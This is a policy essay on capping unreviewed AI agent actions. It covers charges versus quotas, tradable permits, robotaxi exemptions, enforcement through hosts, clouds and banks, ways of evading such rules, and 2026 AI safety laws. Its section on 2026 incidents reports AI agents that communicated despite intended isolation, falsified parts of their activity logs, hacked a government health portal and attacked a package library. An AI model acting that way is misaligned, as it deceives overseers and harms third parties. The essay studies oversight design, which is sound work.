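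Harm can also rise suddenly once activity passes a threshold. Suppose each unreviewed action does 50 cents of harm, but when more than 50,000 a day go through, the insurers keep too few clerks to take over if the agents fail, at an expected cost of $50,000 a day. A $1 charge would let the daily total exceed 50,000 half the time. A $1.20 charge would prevent this, but if restraint turned out to be cheap, the insurers would give up 70,000 actions, and the extra 20,000 would cost them $20,000 to prevent $10,000 of harm. Even the best charge would be worse than the quota by an average of $5,000 a day.

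Weitzman's formula assumes smooth curves near the target, so it doesn't strictly apply to a jump, but he draws the same conclusion about cases where missing the target slightly does great harm. His example is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them would be wasteful, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but it would be better than offering a price and getting too few.

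A rescue planner knows how many aircraft the job needs, but nobody knows how many unreviewed actions would leave insurers unable to settle claims by hand. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 30,000 and 80,000 a day, each further action in that range would add the same $1 to the expected loss. The authority would again face steady harm, and a charge would be better than a quota. The possibility of a threshold is therefore a weak argument for a quota unless someone knows roughly where the threshold is.

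Weitzman, however, thinks planners will often prefer a quota when the slopes themselves are poorly known, because a quota is better at avoiding very bad mistakes. A quota also does better if restraint tends to be expensive just when errors do the most harm. After a hailstorm, for instance, clerks are overworked and each review costs more, while many policyholders are waiting for a windscreen. Insurers that paid a charge instead would cut back on review then.

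The result also depends on the number of firms, and the calculation above treats the insurers as one. If their costs vary independently, high costs at one insurer partly offset low costs at another, so total activity under a charge varies much less. In the case where the quota was better by $2,000 a day, dividing it into fixed shares among ten insurers with independent costs would make it $700 a day worse than the charge. If all ten relied on the same model, their costs would probably rise and fall together, and the quota would regain much of its advantage.

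### Trading permits

Tradable permits keep the total fixed but let review move to the firms that can do it most cheaply. With the ten independent insurers, they would beat fixed shares by $900 a day and slightly outperform the charge.

In the simplest case, two firms each want to take 80,000 unreviewed actions a day, but their combined cap is 100,000, so together they must give up 60,000. Each action given up costs firm A $3 and firm B $1. With equal shares, each firm gives up 30,000, which costs A $90,000 and B $30,000, or $120,000 in all.

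If the firms can trade permits, firm B can sell 30,000 to firm A for $2 each. Firm A can then take all the actions it wanted, and pays $60,000 for permits instead of losing $90,000. Firm B gives up 60,000 actions, which costs it $60,000, but it receives $60,000 for the permits. Trading halves the firms' combined cost from $120,000 to $60,000, and the total is still 100,000 actions a day.

But firm A now takes 80,000 of those actions and reviews none of its work. If the aim is to keep people practised in the job, it has failed at firm A. Firm A's actions may also be more dangerous. Review might cost it $3 per action because it handles disputed claims, which take a clerk longer to check and do more damage when the agent gets them wrong. The trade moved 30,000 unreviewed actions from B to A and saved $60,000. If each of those actions does over $2 more harm at A than at B, the trade made things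 worse.

Requiring more permits for riskier actions wouldn't fully solve the problem. Williams finds in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* that fixed quotas can work better than tradable ones when the regulated things aren't perfect substitutes, even if permits trade at rates that reflect the expected benefits. Tradable quotas are never the best choice if the benefits of restraining one thing don't depend on how much the other is restrained. A mistaken payment and a wrongly refused claim harm different people in different ways, so it would be safer to set separate quotas for payments and claim decisions and forbid trading between them.

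### What AI Cap-and-Trade would cap

*AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes tradable permits for the power AI uses rather than for its autonomy. Companies that do more than a set amount of computing would receive free annual allowances for the power they use to run models for customers. Training would be exempt because capping it could damage research. A company that exceeded its allowance would have to buy allowances from others or pay a heavy penalty.

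The allowance would be

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

In this formula, *O* is the number of calculations the company performs, *B* is a benchmark for the power each calculation should need, and *C* is an adjustment the authority can make for a particular company. A company that needs less power per calculation than the benchmark has allowances left to sell.

This isn't a firm cap, because *O* has no upper limit. If a company doubled its computing while the benchmark fell by 10 per cent, its allowance would rise by 80 per cent. *AI Cap-and-Trade* includes a proof that companies would do less computing under the scheme, but the proof holds each company's allowance fixed and adds a price for every calculation. It therefore shows that companies compute less when computing costs more, but doesn't establish that the total would fall.

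The scheme, like a tax on electricity, would do little to limit unsupervised action, because an insurer that stops reviewing its agents' actions uses no more electricity. The trading rules could be reused for a quota on agent activity if each permit covered one unreviewed action and the total number of permits in the sector stayed fixed.

Banking, which lets companies save unused allowances for later years, is one rule that shouldn't carry over from emissions trading. It makes sense for carbon dioxide because the gas accumulates over decades, so the year in which a company emits it matters little. But an insurer that saved 1,000 permits a day for a year could let through an extra 52,000 actions a day for a week. If the danger comes from exceeding a daily threshold, each permit should expire at the end of its day.

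### Limits on driverless vehicles and drones

Governments already limit the number of some autonomous machines. American car safety standards assume that a vehicle has a human driver, so a company that wants to sell cars without steering wheels or mirrors may need an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Each exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, a limit NHTSA kept in June 2025. Zoox, a robotaxi company, requested the maximum for each of two years, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026). Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026.

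This limit applies to vehicles with unusual designs, however autonomous they are. A driverless taxi with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can meet the standards, so its maker needs no exemption and has no quota. Each manufacturer also has its own limit, so ten manufacturers with exemptions could together add 25,000 vehicles a year.

The number has stayed the same, but the rules around it have loosened. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used to set one list of conditions for a vehicle's whole life. Since June 2025, it has been able to approve a small operation first and widen the terms as the technology improves. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a rule issued in July 2026 lets vehicles qualify even if the company built them before its exemption took effect. NHTSA has also made US-built vehicles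 eligible for a separate research and demonstration exemption, which it granted to more than 460 imported driverless vehicles between 2016 and 2025.

The largest change will come when NHTSA finishes rewriting the standards themselves. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" after that, so the limit of 2,500 could remain in law but no longer restrict anything.

Congress has found it harder to change the number. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised it in steps to 100,000, but the Senate did not pass the bill. A new bill with the same name passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). By June the full committee had approved part of its transport legislation without any major provisions on driverless vehicles (Holland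 & Knight, 2026).

Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes a Washington, D.C., bill, revised in November 2026, that would have capped driverless vehicles at 200 per operator and 800 across the city. He estimates that charging, cleaning and repairs would keep perhaps a third of a fleet off the road at any time, so 200 vehicles might mean about 130 in traffic. The bill also included a fee of 7.5 cents a mile. Adding this to the cap is sensible if congestion depends on how far the cars drive.

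The bill failed on a 3–3 committee vote. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* says that opponents were mainly worried about existing workers, and that the caps and other concessions didn't win them over. According to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, the members who voted against it said they weren't opposed to driverless taxis but didn't want to rush. So a quota may not satisfy people who object to even the first 800 vehicles.

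Ibrahim thinks keeping the cars out will lead to more deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 cities, analysed 271 million miles of its own driving and found 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers have over comparable distances. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. If these figures are right, a cap makes roads more dangerous whenever a passenger has to go back to a human driver because of it. A quota on unreviewed actions could also reduce safety, because Anthropic's software classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

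In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed using fleet size to decide how much scrutiny a drone operator needs. A company delivering packages beyond its staff's line of sight could run up to 100 active drones with a simple permit. To run more, it would need a certificate, which involves closer oversight. Such a limit restrains small operators that want to avoid paperwork, but it doesn't cap the total number of drones flying.

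Some rules limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. Guidelines from China's transport ministry in late 2023 let fully driverless taxis in designated areas rely on remote safety staff, with no more than three vehicles per person. The Washington bill would have let the city's Department of For-Hire Vehicles set its own ratio and limit remote operators' hours. A California law signed in September 2026 will regulate where remote drivers work and how they are licensed, starting in July 2028, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

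A ratio suits vehicles because their number stays fixed when demand rises, but it is harder to apply to software agents that can copy themselves. If an insurer's claims agent split into twenty copies, an inspector would have to decide whether the clerk was supervising one agent or twenty. It would make more sense to limit actions per supervisor. If each clerk could be responsible for at most 500 payments a day, an insurer whose agents made 7,800 payments a day would need 16 clerks, however many copies it ran.

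### Who gets the permits

Pollution schemes often give permits away, partly to discourage companies from moving abroad. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes two ways to do this. One, grandfathering, gives each company permits for a fraction of its past use. If the fraction were 0.6, an insurer that had left 7,800 actions a day unreviewed would get 4,680 permits, while one that had always reviewed everything would get none. Insurers that expected the quota would also have a reason to stop reviewing actions before the authority measured their past use.

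The other way is benchmarking, which ties permits to output. An insurer might get one permit for every two claims it settles, whether or not it reviewed them in the past. This is fairer to careful insurers, but the total number of permits would grow with the number of claims unless the authority kept lowering the rate.

An auction avoids both problems and raises money for the public. But it would cost the insurers more, so they would resist it, and some might move their claims work to another country.

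If permits trade freely, the initial allocation mainly affects which firms profit. Suppose firm B received all 100,000 permits in the two-firm example. At $2 each, firm A would pay $160,000 for the 80,000 it wanted, and firm B would keep 20,000. The two firms would take as many unreviewed actions as before, but B would be much better off.

Quotas pose a greater risk to new companies. An insurer that enters the market after the authority has handed out the permits must buy them from competitors, who might not want to sell. Under the Washington bill, four operators at their individual caps would have reached the city's limit of 800 vehicles. The original version would have let the transport department raise an operator's cap after approving the operator's expansion plan, but the revised version would have required a new law to raise it. An authority could reduce these barriers by reserving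 a tenth of the permits for new firms or by issuing permits that expire each year.

Permit holders also defend a quota once their permits become valuable. New York City limits the number of yellow taxis by requiring each to have a medallion, which its owner can sell. Around 2014, medallions sold for more than $1 million, so owners had a strong interest in keeping the number of medallions down. Then Uber and Lyft began carrying passengers in cars that the city licensed under a different category, and medallions lost most of their value.

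The same could happen to a quota for one sector. If the limit applied to insurance companies, an insurer could outsource its claims desk to a software firm, and 7,800 actions a day would move to the technology sector without anything changing for policyholders. The authority could prevent this by defining the quota by action rather than by company. Every unreviewed payment on an insurance policy would then need a permit, whichever company's agent sent it.

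### Who sets the number

Weitzman mentions in a footnote that if an agency sets the price and the legislature sets the quantity, the price is easier to adjust, but the agency may be more likely to give in to special interests. The American limit on exempted vehicles suggests that fixing a number in law offers only partial protection. Congress has kept the limit at 2,500, but NHTSA has been able to change much of the regulation around it.

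A quota fixed in law would also become outdated quickly, because one new model could change the cost of review at ten insurers in a month. It might be better for the legislature to set a maximum and the grounds for changing the quota, and for an agency to adjust the quota below that maximum and publish its reasons.

Several countries might set quotas separately even though their agents affect one another's citizens. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that the original formula can still guide each country if their uncertainties are independent. A country then does best with a quota if its own harm curve is steeper than its cost curve, and with a charge if it isn't. The formula can't be used to set the level of the quota or charge.

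If the harm comes from staff losing the ability to take over from agents, an authority could look for the right quota by experiment. It could have the ten insurers switch off their agents for a day, with notice to policyholders, and count how many of the usual 100,000 actions their staff completed. If staff completed 40,000, the authority would know that a longer failure would leave 60,000 undone each day, and could decide whether that was acceptable for policyholders. Repeating the test every year would show whether the insurers were losing staff who could do the work. If they were, the authority could lower the quota or require each insurer to keep a minimum number of trained claims handlers.

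## Who can enforce these rules, and how they are evaded

A quota of 50,000 unreviewed actions a day works only if somebody can block any action over the limit. Licences and registries also need a company that the agent has to act through, and that checks what the agent is doing and can stop it. An insurer's claims agent, for example, depends on several such companies. One runs the model, another may rent out the servers, and a wholesaler and a bank act on the agent's requests.

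### What each party can see and refuse

A model host runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. Every instruction and answer passes through those machines, so the host can watch closely and cut a customer off at once. It can also withdraw the model from everyone, whereas no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests on to many AI models. Its report *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) describes how Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to comply with a US export-control directive, which took effect three days after the model's release. Customers got the model back on 1 July.

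The host still can't see whether a clerk approved a payment in the insurer's software, and it may have little reason to find out. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that one of the biggest AI providers has rewritten its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

If the insurer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented servers, it hosts the model itself, but the cloud provider can still refuse it service. Chan and colleagues expect cloud providers to notice large deployments, because these use a lot of computing power. A provider could then ask the customer to prove that its agents carry identifiers or keep logs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) would give cloud providers legal obligations and four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers do, and acting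 against those who break the rules.

This would cover a lot of hardware through very few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It would also reach users the leading developers can't see, since a lot of AI computing power is not in use at the top labs, according to Epoch AI.

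Computing power is a poor guide to autonomy, so a threshold low enough to cover the claims agent would also cover many businesses that have no agents.

Relying parties, such as the wholesaler and the bank, can refuse an agent wherever its model runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that financial institutions could accept only agents with identifiers from trusted deployers. A wholesaler has less reason to be strict, because it loses a sale by refusing an order. It would probably check identifiers only if the law required it or if it stood to lose money on orders from unidentified agents. When an agent rejects a claim inside the insurer's own systems, there is no relying party that could refuse the agent.

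Banks and payment companies already know their customers, and they can also set limits that apply whether a person or an agent sends the instruction, without needing to know which. For example, a bank could hold any business payment above $10,000 until a named employee confirms it on a separate device. It should also apply the rule to daily totals, or a business could avoid the check by splitting $12,000 into two payments of $6,000. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that services could require proof of human identity for high-risk actions.

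The maker of the employee's phone could help at this step. Phones already require a fingerprint or face scan before some payments, and a bank could require the same before it accepts an approval. This would show that a person was there, though not that she read the request. Device makers can do much less about the agents themselves. A phone's operating system can restrict an agent that runs on the phone, but the phone's maker cannot see an agent that runs on a server, and the owner of an ordinary desktop computer can install whatever she likes.

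### Open-weight models and foreign hosts

Controls on hosted models matter most when people can't get the same capability elsewhere. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A rule that applied only to hosted models would therefore control the newest capabilities for less than a year.

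Even that delay doesn't matter for most of the work that makes up total autonomy, because routine tasks such as settling a windscreen claim or booking a delivery don't require the best model. In principle, nearly all of this routine work could move to downloaded models now.

It is harder to say how much of it has moved. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11 per cent in April 2026 to 29 per cent in June. Vercel reports that in July they had 36 per cent of tokens but only about 9 per cent of spending. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through a similar service, OpenRouter, found that open-weight models had about a third of usage by late 2025.

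Regulators could reach all of this traffic, because it all passed through a gateway to a host. Vercel's June figure counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese labs that serve their own models, so it is better evidence about foreign hosting than about private hardware. An American regulator would have trouble inspecting these hosts, but it could order Vercel, an American company, to stop sending them requests.

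Such data leaves out use on private hardware, as *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out about OpenRouter. Such use may be fairly small among businesses. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* expects companies to adopt open-weight models faster than they start running them themselves, because specialist hosts will do it for them. One such host, Together AI, says it handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models locally, found that privacy and freedom from a developer's restrictions attracted people, while complicated software and the better performance of closed models at some tasks put them off.

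So most business use probably still goes through some host. But these figures come from a period with hardly any limits on agents. A quota or charge that applied only to hosted models would give firms a new reason to stop using them, and the firms with the most unreviewed actions would gain the most by doing so.

Running agents on one's own hardware instead of through a model host or cloud provider needn't cost much. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. If one card could handle 1,000 actions a day (an invented figure), an insurer whose agents take 10,000 actions a day could run them all on ten cards for under $25,000. No model host or cloud provider would know, though the insurer's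 bank would still see every payment.

Renting from a foreign host is an easier way to evade the rules than buying hardware. A government can forbid its own insurers to use a host that ignores its rules, and it can check their contracts and invoices. It has much less chance of stopping an individual who opens an account abroad. *Governing Through the Cloud* regards international coverage as essential to oversight by cloud providers, partly for this reason. Until that coverage exists, rules will work better if they are enforced where an agent's actions take effect rather than where the computing happens.

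### Splitting accounts and passing as people

Any rule with a threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it. If banks had to report only customers whose agents send more than 1,000 unreviewed payment instructions a day, an insurer whose agents send 7,800 could send 975 through each of eight banks, and no bank would report it. To detect this, banks would have to report smaller business accounts too, each under the owner's tax number, so that the authority could add up the insurer's instructions across all eight.

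Users can also split the agent itself among models from several companies, and a large deployment spread over five cloud providers could look like five small ones.

An authority could look for accounts that share a device, an address or a pattern of activity. This would find some split accounts, but it would also link family members who share a computer, or small companies that use the same accountant.

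An agent that passes as a person avoids most of these checks. Chan and colleagues think many users will still choose the interfaces that services build for software, because using them is simpler and more efficient than having an agent click through a website. That would make most ordinary use visible. To detect the remaining agents, services would have to rely on tests that distinguish people from software, or on identity checks, which agents might pass with forged or stolen documents.

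Even a good test for disguised agents would turn away some people. Suppose the glass wholesaler gets 1,000 unsigned orders, 100 of them from disguised agents, and its test catches 90 per cent of the agents but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the people. It would refuse 90 agents and 18 people. If only ten of the orders came from agents, it would refuse nine agents and about 20 people. As disguised agents become rarer, people make up a larger share of the refused customers, and a shop that noticed this would soon switch the test off.

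### How long it took to notice the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are a useful test of oversight because the company built the models, ran the agents and kept the logs. It was far better placed to watch the agents than any regulator would be.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. A licence or a card attached to an identifier might have wrongly described each of these agents as working alone.

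It was also hard to work out afterwards what had happened. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale. Activity logs should therefore be stored where the agents can't reach them.

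METR was there by invitation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. An inspector with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to worry about future invitations.

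The second case involved another organisation's system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents the government released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards gained access to a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The agency's staff saw the email the next afternoon and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

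The agency running the portal, which was the relying party, didn't notice the breach until OpenAI told it. The breach was found in logs nearly eight weeks late, and the agency learned of it four weeks after that. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the investigation to examine why government systems failed to detect it. According to CNA, American law doesn't generally require developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models that hasn't yet caused concrete harm.

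It can also take outsiders to establish whose agents were responsible. Attackers hit RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May 2026. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI has said it is investigating. An identifier attached to every outgoing request by the deployer's network, rather than by the agent, might have settled the question immediately.

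These incidents mostly involved research agents at one company, so they don't show how well an insurer would monitor its own agents. We also can't calculate a detection rate from them, because nobody knows how many similar incidents went unnoticed.

### When a fine deters evasion

A firm that cares only about money will evade a rule if the saving is larger than the fine it expects to pay. If *S* is the saving, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of having to pay it, a fine deters evasion only when

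*p* > *S*/*F*

Suppose an insurer avoids a charge of $1 per unreviewed action by hiding about 550 of these actions a day, which saves it about $200,000 a year. If the fine is $1 million, the chance of detection must exceed 20 per cent for hiding them to lose money on average. If the insurer must also pay the $200,000 it avoided, the chance only has to exceed about 17 per cent.

Detection here has to include proving who was responsible and collecting the fine. If the authority notices 40 per cent of cases, proves who was responsible in 60 per cent of those, and collects the fine in 70 per cent of the cases it proves, the insurer pays in only about 17 per cent of all cases. Unless the insurer also has to repay what it saved, evasion is still profitable on average. Missing identifiers and broken chains of sub-agents mostly make it harder to prove who was responsible, so better attribution can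 deter evasion as much as more inspectors can.

Raising the fine also helps, but only up to what the firm can pay. A company with $300,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the chance of its losing everything would have to exceed 67 per cent to deter it. A very large company can pay, but the fine may be too small to deter it. CNA reports that a new California law on AI developers' risk disclosures applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue. If breaking the rule saved $2 million, a single fine wouldn't deter the company even if detection were certain.

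How the law counts violations can therefore matter more than the size of the fine. If each day of hidden actions were a separate violation, the insurer would save about $550 by cheating for a day and risk a $1 million fine. A daily chance of detection above about 0.055 per cent would deter it. But courts might think a possible $365 million a year excessive for avoiding $200,000 in charges, and an insurer that had honestly miscounted would face the same sum.

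Insurance regulators already have a stronger threat, because they can stop a company selling insurance. If losing its licence would cost an insurer $50 million, a 0.4 per cent chance of losing it is enough to offset a saving of $200,000. The threat is less credible than this calculation suggests, because a regulator will rarely close an insurer over a few hundred unreviewed payments a day. Banks and insurers still have far more to lose than a person running an agent at home.

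### Which mechanisms are enforceable

The table gives a judgment of whether an authority could use the tools available in autumn 2026 to make an unwilling firm comply. "In part" means the authority could do so for some firms or actions, usually those it already inspects.

| Mechanism | What somebody must observe | Who could observe it | Easiest evasion | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A valid signature on each request | Relying parties | Send unsigned requests that look human | In part |
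| Registry | Whether the agent or its provider is on the list | Relying parties | Stay off the list and use an ordinary browser | In part |
| Activity log | Whether the record is complete and true | The deployer and an auditor | Run some of the work elsewhere | In part |
| Sector total | All unreviewed actions of one kind | Deployers, with banks as a check on payments | Report too few | Not yet |
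| Autonomy licence | The agent's settings and real human review | The licensing authority | Approve without reading | In part |
| Charge on unreviewed actions | Each action and whether a person reviewed it | Deployers, with banks for payments | Mark actions as reviewed | Not yet |
| Sector quota | A running total across all firms | An authority with live reports | Mark actions as reviewed, or split accounts | Not yet |
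| Limit on actions per supervisor | Staff on duty and the volume of work | An inspector | List supervisors who do other work | In part |
| Liability | The harm and whose agent caused it | The victim and a court | Act through a company with no assets | Now, if the victim can trace the owner |
| Confirmation of large payments | The amount and a second approval | Banks | Give the agent the second device | Now |

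Mechanisms that need a complete count of unreviewed actions, such as charges and quotas, are the furthest from being enforceable. Only the deployer sees all of these actions, and it has the most to gain from leaving some out. Identifiers and registries are easier to start with because they can be useful while incomplete. For example, a wholesaler benefits from recognising even half of the agents it deals with.

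Banks can already enforce a rule that large payments be confirmed because they apply it to everyone, so an agent gains nothing by posing as a human. Clerks who never use agents must therefore confirm their payments too, which seems acceptable above $10,000 but not for every $400 windscreen. The rule also doesn't measure or limit agents' total autonomy, which could keep growing through millions of small actions.

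An authority testing a charge or quota could begin with payments at banks and insurers. The bank keeps its own record of each payment, the firm could lose its licence, and inspectors can visit its office. Starting there would leave out criminals and hobbyists, but they may account for a small share of routine actions. A rule meant to limit the total, rather than to catch the most dangerous agents, can reduce that total substantially without reaching the people most determined to evade the rule.

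### The power of gatekeepers

Every company that can refuse an agent also gains some power over the agent's user, and cloud providers would gain the most. Chan and colleagues warn that because so few providers dominate the market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society, and a provider with weak security could expose the data it collected to attackers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, so if they had to decide whether a competitor's agents complied with the rules, they could delay those agents on the pretext of caution. A duty not to discriminate, like the one in Senator Warner's draft for large platforms, would be worth extending to cloud providers.

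Relying parties could together have a similar effect, even without planning it. If most banks and shops accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have little choice but to use those deployers. Chan and colleagues point out that a certified deployer might keep excessive logs, or offer nothing suitable to someone whose language has few speakers. If only three or four deployers qualified, more agents would also share the same model, so a failure in that model would do more harm, and a rule meant to reduce the danger of total autonomy could increase it.

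Governments would gain power too. The directive on Claude Fable 5 left every customer without the model for more than two weeks, whatever they used it for. A government that could order hosts or banks to refuse particular users could cut off a newspaper or an opposition party within hours.

Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this power. Services could require identifiers only for dangerous activities, such as work with pathogens, and the rules could apply to businesses above a certain size and exempt personal use. Free, open-source software could let people add identifiers to agents they run themselves, and an independent body could certify the identifiers at no charge, as the nonprofit Let's Encrypt does for websites. Instead of relying on refusals, the law could base a user's liability for harm her agent caused partly on whether she complied.

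Each of these would make evasion somewhat easier. If anyone can get an identifier free, a swindler can get a hundred. If personal use is exempt, some businesses will have employees run agents from personal accounts. But the alternative is to give a few companies a veto over nearly everything people do with software, and a determined user could still avoid the controls with a $2,500 graphics card. That is hard to justify for reminders and small purchases. It is easier to defend for large payments, where banks already check customers and a customer refused by one bank can go to another.

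A bank that blocks an agent should have to give the owner a reason, and the owner should be able to appeal to somebody outside the bank. The authority could publish how many agents each bank refused and how many of those refusals it overturned on appeal. This would help show whether a bank was refusing agents because they were dangerous or because their owners were its competitors' customers.

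## Which mechanisms governments are likely to adopt

Banks can already make customers confirm large payments, but it would take a government to require this of every bank. Governments' past decisions are a better guide to what they will require than the merits of each proposal. By early December 2026, at least three American states had passed safety laws for the largest AI developers, while Congress had many bills before it but had passed no comprehensive law. Neither the three state laws nor the leading federal bills limit how much agents do without human review.

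### What the states have passed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) must register by then through a portal the state opened in November 2026. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also pay fees, file a disclosure statement at least every two years and submit a catastrophic risk assessment every quarter, according to WRFA, a New York radio station.

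These duties apply to developers, not to agents or the businesses that run them. If all ten insurers used one developer's agents and tripled the number of payments they let through without review, the developer's entry in New York's register would not change. The insurers don't build frontier models, so they have no duties under the law, whatever their revenue.

The 72-hour rule could still speed up reporting. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident under a law like New York's, OpenAI would have had to report it to the government within 72 hours. New York will also publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it. But without knowing how many actions the agents took, nobody will be able to tell whether a rise in incidents means agents have become more dangerous or just more common.

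Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, with similar requirements and independent audits of whether developers comply. An auditor might find an incident that a developer left out of its reports, but would have no reason to check whether clerks at an insurer read what they approve. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York has set up its own centre to test AI systems, although Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can only study what companies disclose publicly.

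These laws were probably the easiest to pass because they impose costs on very few companies, most of which already publish safety frameworks. By contrast, every insurer, bank and shop that uses agents would have to pay a charge on unreviewed actions.

More states may follow. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats gained six governorships in November and full control of six more states. The White House has resisted such laws even in Republican states. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate. Its Republican author,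 Doug Fiefia, later unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote, and plans to reintroduce the bill.

Congress could also override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would bar states for three years from imposing their own rules on developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. Trahan has since reworked it to let stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. The technology industry's main argument for preemption is that rules should be consistent across states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate where the head of a trade association for computer and communications companies warned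 that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses would struggle to comply. Fiefia replied that three years is a very long time in AI.

The disputed clause covers duties on developers. American states also regulate insurers, and a state could require them to have a person review every refused claim, without mentioning frontier models. This may be the most realistic way for an American government to limit unsupervised action by AI agents in the next few years, because insurance regulators already inspect companies and can revoke their licences.

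### Punishing harm after the fact

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would let companies run agents as they like but make the companies responsible for hacking. According to the senators' news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the aim is to ensure that operators and developers "are held liable for hacking incidents".

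The Hawley-Murphy bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a company that knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. Without the words "had reason to know", a developer could protect itself by never testing whether its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either the company running the agent or the developer.

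Dickinson Wright explains that existing hacking laws generally require somebody to have acted intentionally or knowingly, which is hard to show when a company did not know what its agent was doing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm raised the same problem at a hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September. Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful.

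The bill would do little to restrain total autonomy. If an insurer's agent broke into a wholesaler's system to push an order through, the insurer and the developer might both have to pay. If the same agent wrongly refused a thousand claims, no hacking would have occurred, so the policyholders would have to rely on ordinary insurance and contract law.

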